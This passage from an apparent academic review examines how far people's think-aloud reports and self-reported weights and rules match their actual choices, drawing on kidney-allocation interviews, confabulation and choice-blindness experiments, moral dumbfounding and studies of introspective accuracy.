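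Raw agreement between raters can flatter them. Suppose two raters sort 100 segments into "sets features against each other" and "other", and each puts 80 of them in "other". Raters who worked at random at those rates would still agree on about 68 segments. A common statistic, Cohen's kappa, corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the raters agree on 74 segments, kappa is (0.74 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.19, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Agreement of 74% would therefore be little better than chance here. *General practitioners' reasoning when considering the diagnosis heart failure*, a think-aloud study of family doctors, says its conclusions can be trusted only if the coding is reliable and thinking aloud is a valid method. It is fairly optimistic about validity, citing the team's earlier finding that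 think-aloud data described a clinical decision process at least as well as ratings did.

Last, researchers need to commit to predictions before they see the choices that will test them. A talkative participant will say something compatible with almost any rule, so a reader who already favours one can find support for it. A fairer test is to have raters infer a rule from the transcripts of a person's first thirty pairs, write down what that rule implies for the next thirty, and only then look at the choices.

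### The kidney interviews

Keswani and colleagues ran the most detailed study of what people say while allocating kidneys. Between January and July 2024, they interviewed 20 members of the American public online. They asked each person which features of a patient should and should not count, then presented three pairs of patients. In the first pair, two features that the participant had called relevant favored different patients. The other two pairs were the same for everyone and came from those on which Boerstler and colleagues' volunteers had often changed their answers. The interviewees disagreed with one another on both of these pairs, with 14 of 20 choosing patient A in one and 12 of 20 in the other.

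Ten of the 20 participants described thresholds or other non-linear ways of treating a feature. Three considered only whether a patient had dependents, not how many, and one of them explained that the suffering would be enormous whether one child lost a parent or two did. Seven ignored relevant features when the differences between patients were small. In difficult cases, eight participants said that a single important feature decided their choice, while four gave each patient points. Four changed an opinion they had expressed earlier in the interview, and six expressed uncertainty about their judgments.

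These are good reasons to doubt that a plain weighted sum describes everyone, but they are weaker evidence about any individual's process, partly because of how the interviewers prompted participants. The script for the first pair reads, "Please think out loud and share whatever is going on in your head", which is close to a strict think-aloud instruction. But it comes right after a question about how the participant would determine who should get the kidney. For the later pairs, the scripted prompt is to think out loud "about your reasoning", and the interviewers encouraged people to justify their choices. By then, participants had already told the interviewer which features ought to count, and why. The transcripts are therefore partly explanations, which Ericsson and Simon classify as Level 3.

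The interviews seem to show the effect the theory predicts. Two participants changed their minds about whether dependents mattered when the interviewer asked for their reasons. Another began to take working hours into account while talking through a pair, "even though I said that shouldn't matter". Keswani and colleagues see this as people learning what they value as they deliberate. They may be right, and such learning may even be desirable, but it also means that these participants' final explanations don't describe how they would have decided if nobody had asked.

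The background information may have shaped the rules too. Participants learned from the script that life expectancy on dialysis averages 5–10 years, and four of them treated waiting time as important only when it fell in that range. Someone who hadn't heard that figure might not have a threshold there.

Some remarks also fit more than one rule. One participant reported placing more weight on waiting time in the third pair because the patients were closer on the other features. Keswani and colleagues count this as an example of a feature's importance depending on context. But a person with fixed weights could say the same thing, because when the patients barely differ on everything else, waiting time decides which one scores higher and will feel as though it counts for more.

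Another participant gave patient A three points and patient B two, then added that dependents and years of life weighed more. A simple count and a weighted sum both favour A, so we can't tell from the choice or the explanation which one the participant used.

Two of the researchers coded the transcripts independently and discussed their differences, using reflexive thematic analysis, which they chose over a fixed codebook because it was more flexible. This method suits a study looking for themes, but it doesn't produce a score for agreement between coders. The counts also depend on the definitions used. Keswani and colleagues report uncertainty in six of the 20 interviews, whereas Flanigan and Si, who used a broader definition, found indecision in 18 of them.

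After the three choices, the interviewers described five strategies and asked how well each matched the participant's own. Three were about gut feeling, regret and satisfaction, one used if-then rules with cutoffs, and one gave each feature a priority weight. Most people picked the priority-weight strategy as the best match. They could say which features weighed more, but not by how much.

That result doesn't clearly support weighted sums, because the description mentioned trying to "add and/or compare" the weights, and someone who only ever consults her top priority could honestly accept it. Many participants also confused how they had decided with the policy they would recommend, an easy mistake after an interviewer has asked them to imagine joining a hospital committee that writes the rules. Keswani and colleagues concluded that the reasons people gave while choosing revealed more than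 these ratings did.

### Testing a model on rules taken from interviews

Cousins and colleagues, a team that includes most of the interviewers' co-authors, say that the decision rules people report motivated their two-stage models. They cite the interviews for thresholds and for counting up advantages. They also drew the rules for their simulated deciders from interviews.

Using reports this way to generate hypotheses is sound. Ericsson and Simon quote the psychologist Karl Lashley, who wrote in 1923 that introspection may make "the preliminary survey" but objective measurement must follow. They thought that verbal reports, properly collected, could do more than that. Without the interviews, a modeller might never have thought to distinguish only between having any dependents and having none. The simulations were then a fair test of whether the method can find such a threshold where one exists.

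The argument becomes circular if someone takes the method's success as evidence that people decide this way. The reasoning would run as follows:

1. People say they use thresholds.
2. Researchers build a model that can represent thresholds.
3. They program simulated deciders to use thresholds.
4. The model finds the thresholds.
5. So the model captures how people decide.

Only the first step involves observing people. Steps 2 to 4 would have gone the same way even if the interviewees had invented their thresholds on the spot. For example, the dialysis figure in the interview script could have influenced the first simulated decider's six-year threshold for waiting time, and recovering that threshold from simulated choices would not show where it came from.

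Testing a model on real choices can avoid this circularity, because people were free to choose in ways the model could not fit. Cousins and colleagues fit their models to real choices, but the two-stage model was about as accurate as a plain weighted sum, so those choices did not support the reported rules over the simpler alternative. The researchers also could not check a report against the choices of the person who made it, because the interviewees made only three choices each, far too few to fit a model, and the people who made hundreds of choices were in a separate study.

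Researchers still need a report and a long series of choices from the same person. If a woman says while deciding that it makes no difference to her whether a patient has one dependent or two, she should choose about evenly between patients who differ only in that way. A model that gives 0.9 points per dependent predicts that she will choose the patient with two dependents 71% of the time. A few dozen such pairs could show fairly clearly whether her choices fit her report or the model, if the researchers record the prediction first.

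### Transcripts at scale

Coding transcripts by hand is slow, which is one reason few studies combine transcripts with many choices. Two members of Wurgaft and colleagues' team hand-coded 50 Game of 24 transcripts, which took 8 hours and 15 minutes on average. At that pace, all 4,947 usable transcripts would have taken 816 hours. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model, coded them all in under two hours for $74.

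The coding captured steps as well as topics. The language model turned each transcript into a graph in which each point is a set of numbers still available and each line is an operation the player considered. A program checked the graphs for impossible steps and sent faulty ones back for correction. The researchers measured agreement by how much editing was needed to turn one coder's graph into another's. All seven language models they tried matched the human coders less closely than the humans matched each other, although the best came close. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones would probably do better.

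Players solved only 20% of the problems that required division. The graphs showed that 47% of those who failed never mentioned trying division, so many of them apparently didn't think of it, rather than getting the arithmetic wrong. The answers alone could not have shown this. Similarly, thinking aloud might reveal that someone who gives no weight to a patient's dependents never noticed that line of the profile.

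The data are also incomplete. The researchers gave people practice and used software that checked every 20 seconds and prompted anyone who had gone too quiet. They still had to discard 1,240 of 6,400 recordings, nearly a fifth, because these contained nothing relevant to the task. The graphs also could not represent some of what people did say, such as a hunch that the solution must involve multiplication. Moral deliberation would be harder for any such scheme to represent, because it has no fixed set of legal moves.

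Xie, Jagadish and colleagues (2026), in *Think-Aloud Reshapes Automated Cognitive Model Discovery Beyond Behavior*, went further and checked transcripts against choices. Their 72 participants thought aloud before each of 19 choices between gambles. For each person, a language model then wrote candidate decision models as short computer programs, trying to improve on the best one so far. In one condition the researchers gave it only the person's choices, and in the other they also gave it the transcripts. They scored every candidate on ten choices withheld from the language model.

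Adding the transcripts led to better-scoring models for 59.7% of participants, and the average improvement was statistically significant. It also changed the type of model for 69.4% of participants. The most common shift was away from models that calculate a value for each gamble and directly compare the two. The models that replaced them first transform and combine the gains, losses and probabilities within each gamble.

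The improvement in prediction is the more convincing result. It suggests that what people said contained information about their later choices that their earlier choices did not, which would be unlikely if their talk had nothing to do with how they chose. But predictions did not improve for four in ten participants, and the ten test choices were also used to guide the search for better models, so they were not a completely independent test.

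The change in model type is harder to interpret. Xie and colleagues ran each search ten times and kept the best result, but they don't report how often two searches based on choices alone would end with different types of model. With so few choices per person, that might happen often. The two main types are also similar, since both assign a value to each gamble before selecting one. The transcripts may have led the language model towards the participant's own process, or towards programs that resemble the way people talk about gambles.

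Moral dilemmas have been studied this way much less. *Modeling Wise Decision Making* (2025) uses think-aloud reports about moral dilemmas, which it presents as pictures to reduce the cultural bias of written stories. It feeds the reports into a fuzzy-logic system, a program in which things can belong to a category by degree. But the system's 21 rules come from theories of wisdom, not from the speakers, so it assesses how wisely someone responds rather than recovering the rule they used to choose. Xie and colleagues' method could be applied to kidney allocation with little change. Volunteers would think aloud through the early pairs, then make a few hundred more choices in silence.

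## When do people give false reasons for their moral judgments?

Most people explain a moral choice only when asked afterwards, and they usually give a reason that sounds sensible. Psychologists have tested such reasons by changing one detail of a situation, measuring how the change affects what people do, and then asking people what influenced them. People are confabulating when they sincerely deny an influence that the experiment has demonstrated, or sincerely report one that had no effect.

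### Causes that nobody mentions

The best-known experiments of this kind are in Nisbett and Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In one, they laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings and asked 52 passers-by which pair was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice, and when asked whether it could have played a part, nearly everyone denied it.

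In another experiment, 81 students memorised pairs of words and later named examples of various things. Some of the pairs hinted at particular answers. For instance, students who had learned "ocean–moon" were more likely to name Tide when asked for a detergent. On average, the hints raised the frequency of the expected answers from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could still recall the pairs, but they almost never gave them as a reason. Instead, they said that their mother used Tide, or that they liked the box.

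Nisbett and Wilson also discuss a case with more moral weight, Bibb Latané and John Darley's finding that people are less likely to help someone in distress when more bystanders are present. Latané and Darley asked their participants in every way they could think of whether the other bystanders had influenced them, and the participants kept saying no.

Nisbett and Wilson argue that when people report why they did something, they judge which causes would be plausible, using theories they share with others in their culture, rather than recalling the process itself. For example, it seems plausible to people that they thought of a detergent because their mother used it, but not that they thought of it because of a word list. These theories are often right, so people can report a cause correctly without having observed it.

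Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this idea in an experiment. Participants read a long job application from a woman who wanted to be a crisis counsellor. The researchers varied five facts, including whether she was attractive, whether she had excellent grades and whether she had spilled coffee during her interview. Participants rated her intelligence, likeability, sympathy and flexibility, then reported how each fact had affected each rating. Other people, the observers, never saw the application and guessed how such facts would affect their own ratings.

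For intelligence, the participants' reports had a correlation of .94 with the facts' actual effects. For the other three ratings, the correlations were −.31, .14 and .11. The observers' guesses were about as accurate as the participants' reports on every rating, with a correlation of .98 for intelligence. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that even an accurate report is no evidence of self-knowledge unless it is more accurate than an observer's guess.

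The same comparison would be useful in a kidney study. Suppose a volunteer says that years gained mattered most to her, and the fitted weights match. If strangers would have guessed the same about anybody, the researcher has learned nothing specific to her from her report. Her report would be more informative if she described an unusual priority, such as giving no weight to dependents, and her choices matched it.

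### How much the experiments prove

Ben Newell and David Shanks offered another reading of the stocking experiment in a 2014 review of research on unconscious influences. Suppose shoppers look from left to right and switch to the next pair whenever it seems at least as good as the best so far. With identical stockings, they will often end up with the last pair. Position then affects the choice only through the order of the comparisons, and a shopper who says "this pair seemed a little better" is reporting the judgment that decided her choice. She is correct to deny that she chose the pair because it was on the right. A decision model with a weight for "on the right" would predict her choice well but misdescribe how she made it.

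The job-application experiment has problems of its own. Each participant read only one version, so no participant could compare her reactions to the applicant with and without the spilled coffee. Each correlation also rests on only five pairs of averages, one for each fact, so a correlation of .14 is compatible with both very poor and quite good self-knowledge.

Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller replied in 1978 that Nisbett and Wilson had not defined the mental processes that people supposedly cannot report, and had used inappropriate statistical tests. When Smith and Miller reanalysed the data from the job-application experiment, they found clear evidence that participants had some access to what had influenced them. They recommended studying when people have such access rather than whether they have it at all.

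*Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) objects that Nisbett and Wilson reviewed earlier research selectively and that their comparison of participants with observers is confounded. Two people can give the same answer on different grounds. A participant may remember that the coffee put her off, while a stranger only guesses that it would. Their agreement therefore doesn't show that the participant was guessing too. But a researcher who has only their answers can't tell whether she knew, so the comparison is still a sensible safeguard when using self-reports as evidence.

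Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged that they had chosen situations in which they expected people to be wrong. They also acknowledged that some participants may have denied an influence to avoid looking foolish, and that some may have been right that another cause mattered more. They accepted that their studies could not show that people are never accurate. People might do better, for example, if a researcher told them beforehand to watch their own thinking and then interrupted them in the middle of a decision.

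### Arguing for the opposite opinion

The stocking buyers knew which pair they had picked, but people in research on choice blindness seem to lose track even of what they chose. In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) asked 120 people to choose the more attractive of two faces, 15 times. Three of those times, the experimenter used a card trick to hand back the wrong photograph and asked why they had chosen it. Participants objected at once in only 13% of these cases, and in most of the others they explained why they preferred a face they had rejected.

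A preference between two strangers' faces may be weak. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, ran the same kind of test on moral opinions. They gave 160 people in a park a two-page survey on a clipboard, with 12 statements to rate from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). Some people rated general principles, and others rated issues then in the Swedish news, such as whether the government should be allowed to monitor e-mail to fight crime.

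The trick worked as follows:

1. Some of the statements on the first page were printed on a slip of paper, lightly glued over a second set that said the opposite.
2. The participant rated the statements and folded the first page behind the clipboard, where the slip stuck to a patch of stronger glue.
3. When the participant turned back, the slip was gone. The ratings were unchanged, but two of the statements now had the reverse meaning. Someone who had agreed that the state "ought to be forbidden" to monitor e-mail now appeared to have agreed that it "ought to be permitted" to.
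4. The experimenter asked the participant to read three answers aloud, two of them reversed, restated each position ("so you do agree that...?") and asked for an explanation.

Participants corrected 44% of the reversed principles and 50% of the reversed issues, including cases in which they said only at the end that something had felt wrong. 69% of participants missed at least one reversal. Nearly a third of the reversals went undetected even when the original rating was at either end of the scale (1 or 9). People who said they held strong moral views in general were no better at noticing reversals. Politically active people were better at noticing them in the topical issues than in the abstract principles.

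Many participants who didn't notice that an answer had been reversed then defended the reversed answer. Three raters read the transcripts without knowing the original answers and judged what position each speaker held. Counting only cases where all three agreed, 53% of participants argued for the opposite of their original view at least once. The strength of the arguments also matched the reversed rating, so someone whose answer had been changed from 2 to 8 tended to argue as someone who had chosen 8 would.

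Participants who argued for the opposite view did not necessarily invent their arguments entirely. Somebody who mildly opposes surveillance can usually think of points in its favour, and may have considered them while answering. But these participants were wrong to claim that those points explained their rating.

Hall and colleagues note that their results also challenge the idea that moral judgments come from gut feelings, because the reversed statement should then have felt wrong. *Is the Emotional Dog Blind to Its Choices?* tested a related prediction, that people would be more likely to reject a reversed answer if they first had time to react to the behaviour afresh. Participants judged whether various behaviours were wrong, then later reread some of the descriptions and were shown the opposite of their original answer as if it were their own. Half saw the false answer while rereading,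 and half saw it only afterwards. The second group was no more likely to reject the false answer.

### Did they really fail to notice?

People might fail to notice a false answer because they never knew their reasons, or because nobody helped them remember. In *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?*, Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues (2013) repeated the experiment with faces on 30 students and added a guided interview for some of the swaps. The interviewer returned the photograph face down and helped the student recall the moment of choosing with questions such as "When you see the pictures, what happens?", but never asked why the student had made the choice. The student turned the photograph over only after this interview, which lasted between 17 and 45 minutes.

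Students detected 20 of 25 swaps after a guided interview, compared with 16 of 48 without one. Some of these detections came after students had learned about the trick and were looking through the pictures for swaps. Without those cases, the counts are 17 of 25 and 9 of 48, so the interview's advantage is larger. One weakness is that the interviewer knew which photographs had been swapped. Petitmengin and colleagues checked that the interviewer had not described the faces, but it is harder to rule out hints from the interviewer's tone or persistence.

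It is also unclear whether the interview improved the students' knowledge of their reasons or only their memory of the faces. To detect a swap, a student has to remember which face she chose, and spending half an hour picturing it should help. But she could remember the face perfectly and still be wrong about what attracted her to it. The students described steps, such as taking in the whole face and then focusing on the mouth, but detecting the swap doesn't confirm that they took those steps. A recording of their eye movements could have provided some evidence. Such interviews would also be impractical for hundreds of kidney choices, since the average choice here took only about three seconds.

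*Restoring sight in choice blindness* (Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues, 2025) raises the more basic doubt that many people notice the swap but keep quiet. In the first experiment, 41 people chose between photographs on a computer, which then showed the wrong picture eight times. Participants reported 56% of these swaps at the time. After they learned about the manipulation and saw all the pairs again, they correctly identified 84%. Ten people had reported none of the swaps at the time, but they later identified almost seven of their eight on average. Nine of the ten said they had assumed that the wrong pictures were part of the experiment.

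The later identifications could partly be inferences, since a person who remembers discussing one picture and now prefers the other can work out that the pictures were swapped. But people's pupils also widened more when the wrong picture appeared, whether or not they reported it, which suggests that many noticed at the time. Eight of the ten silent participants said they had still given reasons for the picture on the screen. They were playing along rather than confabulating, because they did not believe what they were saying.

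Social pressure also seems to matter. *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness* found that people were more likely to report a mismatch when the experimenter seemed less reliable. But Vogel, in a doctoral thesis from Lund, found that choice blindness persists even when people are told to look for swaps, so politeness cannot be the whole explanation.

Genuine blindness was probably more common in the moral survey than in the computer experiment. Participants in the survey could easily have said that they had misread a statement, and few said afterwards that they had noticed something without mentioning it. They could also see their own pen marks on the paper, which are normally excellent evidence of what someone answered. But nobody measured their pupils, so the proportion who were playing along is unknown.

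### Principles people follow but cannot state

Both lines of research rely on manipulations that rarely occur outside a laboratory. Cushman, Young and Hauser (2006), in *The Role of Conscious Reasoning and Intuition in Moral Judgment*, used no tricks. They first established which principles shaped people's judgments and then asked whether people could state them. The three principles were:

- Action: causing harm is worse than allowing the same harm to happen.
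- Intention: harming someone as a means to a goal is worse than harming them as a foreseen side effect.
- Contact: harming someone by touching them is worse than harming them without touching them.

Visitors to a website rated how permissible it was to harm someone in a series of scenarios, which came in pairs that differed in one respect. In the two versions of one pair, which tests the intention principle, a man pulls a lever to save five people from a runaway boxcar. In the first, the lever drops a bystander onto the track so that his body slows the car. In the second, the lever diverts the car to a side track and, as a side effect, drops the bystander there. Ratings from 332 people were consistent with the principles in all 18 pairs, and the difference was statistically significant in 17.

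The researchers then showed participants some pairs of their own answers side by side and asked them to justify the difference. The table shows the share of the 526 justifications that contained each feature. A justification could contain more than one feature.

| What the justification contained | Action | Intention | Contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| A difference between the cases that accounts for the ratings | 81% | 32% | 60% |
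| Uncertainty about how to justify the ratings | 5% | 22% | 4% |
| A denial that the cases differ morally | 2% | 17% | 13% |
| A supposed slip, or facts that were not in the scenario | 10% | 29% | 32% |

People could usually state the action principle but usually not the intention principle. *A Dissociation Between Moral Judgments and Justifications* (Hauser, Cushman and colleagues, 2007) also studied the intention principle, in a large web sample, and found a gap between what people judge and how they justify it. Most people could identify the contact principle, but some then rejected it. One participant admitted being "fooled by the line-pulling seeming more passive than the man-pushing".

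Some people who gave poor justifications may have had no principle to report. People's ratings vary by chance, and the intention principle had a small average effect in most of its pairs, so some people's two ratings may have differed only by chance. For them, "I must have clicked the wrong button" could be true. To check for this, Cushman and colleagues adjusted for the size of the effect in each pair, and the differences between the principles remained. They also compared how often people claimed slips or invented facts. People did so after 9% of the intention and contact pairs they had judged but only 5% of the action pairs, although the scenarios were built alike. The researchers concluded that at least some of these explanations were confabulations.

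Anyone who sees two scenarios side by side can work out the difference by comparing them. The good justifications (81%) therefore show that people can put the action principle into words, but not that they consciously applied it when they gave their ratings. Cushman and colleagues note that their method is better at ruling out conscious reasoning than at establishing it.

These results suggest that when participants deny that a factor influenced them, their denial is weaker evidence against a decision model that includes it. A model with a term for intended harm would correctly describe many of these participants, even though quite a few of them would tell the researcher that intention made no moral difference.

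### Reasons that disappear under questioning

The most famous evidence that people judge without reasons comes from an unpublished 2000 study by Jonathan Haidt, Fredrik Björklund and Scott Murphy. The study used a story about Julie and Mark, a brother and sister who decide to make love once while on holiday. They use two kinds of contraception, enjoy it, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. An interviewer asked participants whether this was acceptable and then challenged every objection, pointing to the contraception if someone mentioned birth defects and to the lack of any emotional damage if someone raised that.

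At the start, 20% of participants said the siblings' behaviour was acceptable, and by the end only 32% did. Many of the others ran out of arguments and said they just knew it was wrong. Haidt and his colleagues called this moral dumbfounding, which means stubbornly keeping a judgment without reasons to support it. According to Stanley (2019), similar effects have appeared with other taboos, including eating a pet dog. Haidt took the results to show that moral judgments come from quick intuitions and that people look for reasons afterwards.

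Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015), in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, argue that people had reasons for their judgments but the interview made them stop giving those reasons. They first asked 24 students how believable the story was. On a scale from 0 to 100, the claim that sex would not harm the siblings' relationship scored 25, and the claim that it would have no bad consequences scored 20. A person who doesn't believe the act was harmless has an obvious reason to condemn it.

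Next, they re-created the interview with 28 other students, of whom 21 disapproved. After the interviewer insisted that no harm had occurred or would occur, nobody changed their verdict, but the average number of reasons they gave fell from about two to 0.3. Fifteen of the 21 appeared dumbfounded, choosing the statement that they had no strong reason and just felt it was wrong. But when the interviewer asked what they actually believed, all 21 said they could not accept that there would be no bad consequences.

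The researchers pointed out this inconsistency to 17 of them, who all agreed that they should not have withdrawn their reasons. Some could not explain why they had done so. Most said that they had felt pressured or thought they were supposed to answer as if no harm were possible. In a third study, Royzman and colleagues accounted for people's beliefs about harm and their views on whether harmless acts can be wrong, and estimated the rate of true dumbfounding at about zero.

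That may overcorrect. People could believe that the siblings came to harm because they already condemn them, which would make the belief itself an after-the-fact reason. The second study also gave people a list of five possible harms, which makes reasons easier to produce. The third study guarded against some of this by collecting people's verdicts and their beliefs about harm four weeks apart, but a delay cannot establish which came first. The experiments do show that an interviewer can get people to say they have no reasons when they have several.

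These participants withheld considerations they still believed in. This is almost the reverse of what worried Nisbett and Wilson, whose participants cited causes that had not influenced them. If an interviewer tells a kidney volunteer that a consideration is irrelevant, or keeps pressing her to defend it, she may stop mentioning it but still use it in her decisions.

### What makes a false report likelier

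Nisbett and Wilson expected reports to be accurate when the true cause is easy to notice and plausible, and there are few other plausible causes. The later experiments broadly fit that account, though social pressure also affects the reasons people give. The account suggests that people will be right about some of their reasons for kidney allocation decisions and wrong about others.

People deciding who should get a kidney should do fairly well at naming the features that mattered to them. A patient's profile contains only a few facts, all of them visible, and most are respectable reasons for giving someone a kidney. The main danger is that people will also name plausible reasons that didn't affect their decision. Someone who decided on waiting time alone can see dependents on the same screen, knows that dependents are a good reason, and may sincerely add them to her account. The direct test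 of people's accuracy is to compare the weights they report with the weights fitted to their decisions, as psychologists have done since the 1960s.

People are unlikely to report causes that seem implausible. A volunteer choosing between patients probably won't say that she tends to pick the one on the right, or that ten extra years seemed few because the previous patient stood to gain 25. People can also overlook a cause when it is something that didn't happen. Nisbett and Wilson give the example of a man who correctly senses that somebody dislikes him, mainly from that person's lack of friendliness. He may well overlook this reason because there is no particular incident to remember.

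People may misreport an unflattering cause of their judgments because they hide it or are slow to suspect it. The contact principle suggests that they may also recognise the cause and then reject it. For example, a volunteer who passes over obese patients might recognise that obesity influenced her choices but say, "That shouldn't count." She would be telling the researcher which policy she endorses, and the model's fitted weight for obesity could still describe her choices accurately.

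Delay makes each of these problems worse. Nisbett and Wilson expected explanations to become more stereotyped over time, because people forget what they noticed and fill the gap with a theory. This is another reason to distrust summaries that volunteers give at the end of a long session.

People may be especially likely to misreport how they combine reasons. They learn many theories about which reasons are good, but perhaps only one about how to combine them: that a careful person weighs the pros and cons. Someone who decides on the first difference between the options could therefore honestly report having weighed everything. This would help explain why most of Keswani and colleagues' interviewees chose the description with priority weights, although some of them had described deciding on a single feature.

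### Which failures would defeat validation

Researchers often group these findings together as evidence that people don't know their own minds, but they threaten validation in different ways.

People who fail to notice a swap are mistaken about what they answered. This mistake most directly casts doubt on endorsement as evidence, because there too a researcher shows people an account of themselves and sees whether they object. If half of all reversed moral opinions go uncorrected, a lack of objection is weak evidence that an account is right. The swap experiments have little bearing on think-aloud reports, because nobody gives the speaker a false answer to explain.

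Inventing a cause does the most damage to the case for asking people how they decide. That case first assumes that people know how they decide, and people who invent a cause don't know, even though they are sincere. Inventing a cause can also produce false confirmation. If a volunteer describes herself using the common theory that careful people weigh everything, and the researcher has fitted a weighted sum, her description will match the model whether or not she decides that way. Unless the researcher can show that the volunteer's reports are more accurate than a stranger's guesses, the match is not evidence for the model.

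Being unable to state the principle behind a judgment is a less serious problem than giving a false reason for it. People who say they don't know why they judged two cases differently cannot confirm a model, but they don't falsely confirm one either. They may still reject a correct model, or leave out the part of it that they cannot put into words. A researcher can look for that part as Cushman and colleagues did, by giving people pairs of cases that differ in only one respect and seeing whether their judgments change.

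## How accurately can people report their own weights and rules?

Researchers can check a volunteer's claim that waiting time mattered most to her. They fit a model to her choices, ask her how much each feature counted and what rule she used, and compare her answers with the model. Experiments on false reasons mostly show what influenced a group on average, but this comparison gives a result for each person, which researchers need to validate a model of one individual.

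Early studies examined expert judges. In 1969, for example, Paul Slovic had stockbrokers assess more than a hundred companies. He estimated their weights with linear regression, which finds the weighted sum closest to a person's judgments, and compared them with the weights the brokers reported. In a 1971 review of such studies, Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein concluded that judges tended to overestimate how much they relied on minor pieces of information and underestimate how much they relied on a few major ones. In *Assessing Metacognitive Knowledge in Subjective Decisions*, Cash and Oppenheimer (2024) consider the estimates in these studies noisy, and add that making so many judgments probably tired people and led them to use simpler rules than they normally would.

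In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) describe the earlier results as mixed. Their more basic objection is that earlier researchers assumed everybody adds up weighted features, and so could mistake a failure of the model for a failure of self-knowledge. Suppose a man gives people credit for having dependents, but no more for several than for one. A weighted sum can badly understate how much dependents matter to him. If he then says that having a dependent matters a great deal to him, the researcher will mark his accurate report as wrong.

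### Homes and films

Morris and colleagues fitted several rules to each person's choices. In their five studies, 723 Americans made choices and another 421 observed someone else's. Each person in the first group made 100 choices between two options described by nine features. In two studies, the options were homes to rent, with features such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. In a third, they were real films rated on qualities such as plot and dialogue, and participants later had to watch the trailer of a film they had picked. The researchers told people to pay attention to how they were choosing, but not that they would have to report it.

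The basic rule was a weighted sum. The other rules simplified it with one or two of three heuristics:

- Single feature: decide on one feature and ignore the rest.
- Equal weights: count some features equally and ignore the others.
- Better or worse: for each feature, note which option is better but not by how much.

The third heuristic can be used alone or with either of the others, which makes six rules, including the weighted sum. A weighted sum can imitate simpler rules, so the fitting procedure penalised flexibility. The weighted sum described only 40% of participants. When the researchers tested the procedure on simulated decision-makers, it identified the right heuristics for more than 80% of them and recovered their weights almost perfectly.

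After choosing, participants reported their weights in three ways. They rated how much they had cared about each feature, ticked the features they had cared about at all, and named the one they had used most. For each heuristic, they read descriptions of someone who used it and someone who didn't, then rated which description better matched how they had chosen.

The reported weights matched the fitted ones well. For each person, Morris and colleagues correlated the two sets of weights across the nine features. The correlation averaged .80 and .86 in the two studies of homes and .57 in the study of films. Reported weights differed from fitted ones by an average of 0.13, 0.12 and 0.21, respectively, on a scale from −1 to 1.

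Some of this accuracy was easy to achieve, because about half the people choosing homes used a single feature and could score a perfect 1 by naming it. Without them, the average correlations were still .75 and .82, and .52 for films. Participants also knew more than just which features they had ignored, since the averages for each person's three most heavily weighted features alone were .71, .80 and .42.

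Morris and colleagues described the studies of homes to 147 decision scientists, who did not expect this result. Their predictions of the correlation averaged .44. Three predicted .80, and none predicted a higher figure. Senior faculty were the most pessimistic, with an average prediction of .32, perhaps because they had spent longer in a field that took Nisbett and Wilson's conclusions for granted.

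### Weights are easier to report than rules

The results for rules were much weaker. In the two studies of homes, 35% and 36% of participants correctly reported all three heuristics that made up their rule, and in the study of films, 47% did. By guessing, one in six would have been right. People clearly know something about how they combine features, but most misdescribed it even after reading a plain account of each alternative. The decision scientists had predicted 36%, so they were right to be pessimistic about rules.

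Getting all three heuristics right is a strict standard, because someone with an independent 70% chance of being right about each one would get all three right only 34% of the time. The fitting procedure also makes mistakes, so even a person with perfect self-knowledge would sometimes be scored as wrong. On a more forgiving measure, people who had used a heuristic were about twice as likely to report it as people who hadn't. But people's ratings were off by an average of about 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with a little over 0.4 by chance.

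The difference between weights and steps matters for process fidelity because someone can report their weights accurately but be badly wrong about their steps. For example, they might decide only by years of life gained, but afterwards report that every feature had some influence.

| Feature | Fitted weight | Reported weight |
|---|---|---|
| Years of life gained | 1 | 0.9 |
| Years on the waiting list | 0 | 0.3 |
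| Dependents | 0 | 0.3 |
| Weekly working hours | 0 | 0.2 |
| Obesity level | 0 | 0.2 |

The two columns correlate at .99, even though she says she weighed five features and she used only one. This is because correlation depends on which numbers are relatively high and low, not on whether the low ones are zero.

Morris and colleagues' scoring method would be even more lenient toward her. They weighted each of the three report formats by the probability, according to the fitted models, that the person had used the corresponding rule. If someone appeared to use a single feature, the score therefore depended mainly on the question that required everyone to name one. She would get full credit for naming years gained, whatever she had said about the other four features. Morris and colleagues found similar results when they analysed the weights in other ways, so the scoring method doesn't explain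 away their main finding. But a high score for weights isn't evidence that someone knows how many features she used.

People who know their weights better may not know their rules better. People choosing films were less accurate about their weights than people choosing homes were, but more accurate about their rules.

Individuals' accuracy also ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance. Some of that spread must be noise, since each correlation is calculated from only nine features. Morris and colleagues tested whether traits such as reasoning ability, attention, experience with such choices and people's ratings of their own insight explained the rest. None predicted accuracy once the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons. Researchers therefore can't identify accurate reporters by asking people how well they know themselves.

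### What a paid observer can infer

Morris and colleagues also compared people's reports with strangers' guesses, as Nisbett and Wilson had, but gave the strangers a better chance of guessing correctly. Each observer was paired with one decider, saw all 100 pairs of options, and clicked on whatever the decider had picked. Observers then answered the same questions about the decider's weights and rule. Only the observers earned a bonus for accuracy.

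The deciders still did better than the observers. For homes, their reported weights had an average correlation of .80 with the fitted ones, compared with about .63 for the observers. For films, the figures were .57 and about .32. Deciders were also 24% to 35% more likely to name the exact rule. The evidence for an advantage was weaker for rules than for weights, and on one of the film measures the advantage on rules was not statistically significant.

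Observers reached a correlation of .63 using only a record of someone else's choices and some common sense about homes. So if a kidney volunteer's report matches her fitted weights with a correlation of .80, most of that match could come from what any attentive person could work out. Only her margin over an observer supports her claim to special knowledge, and few studies of moral choice measure it.

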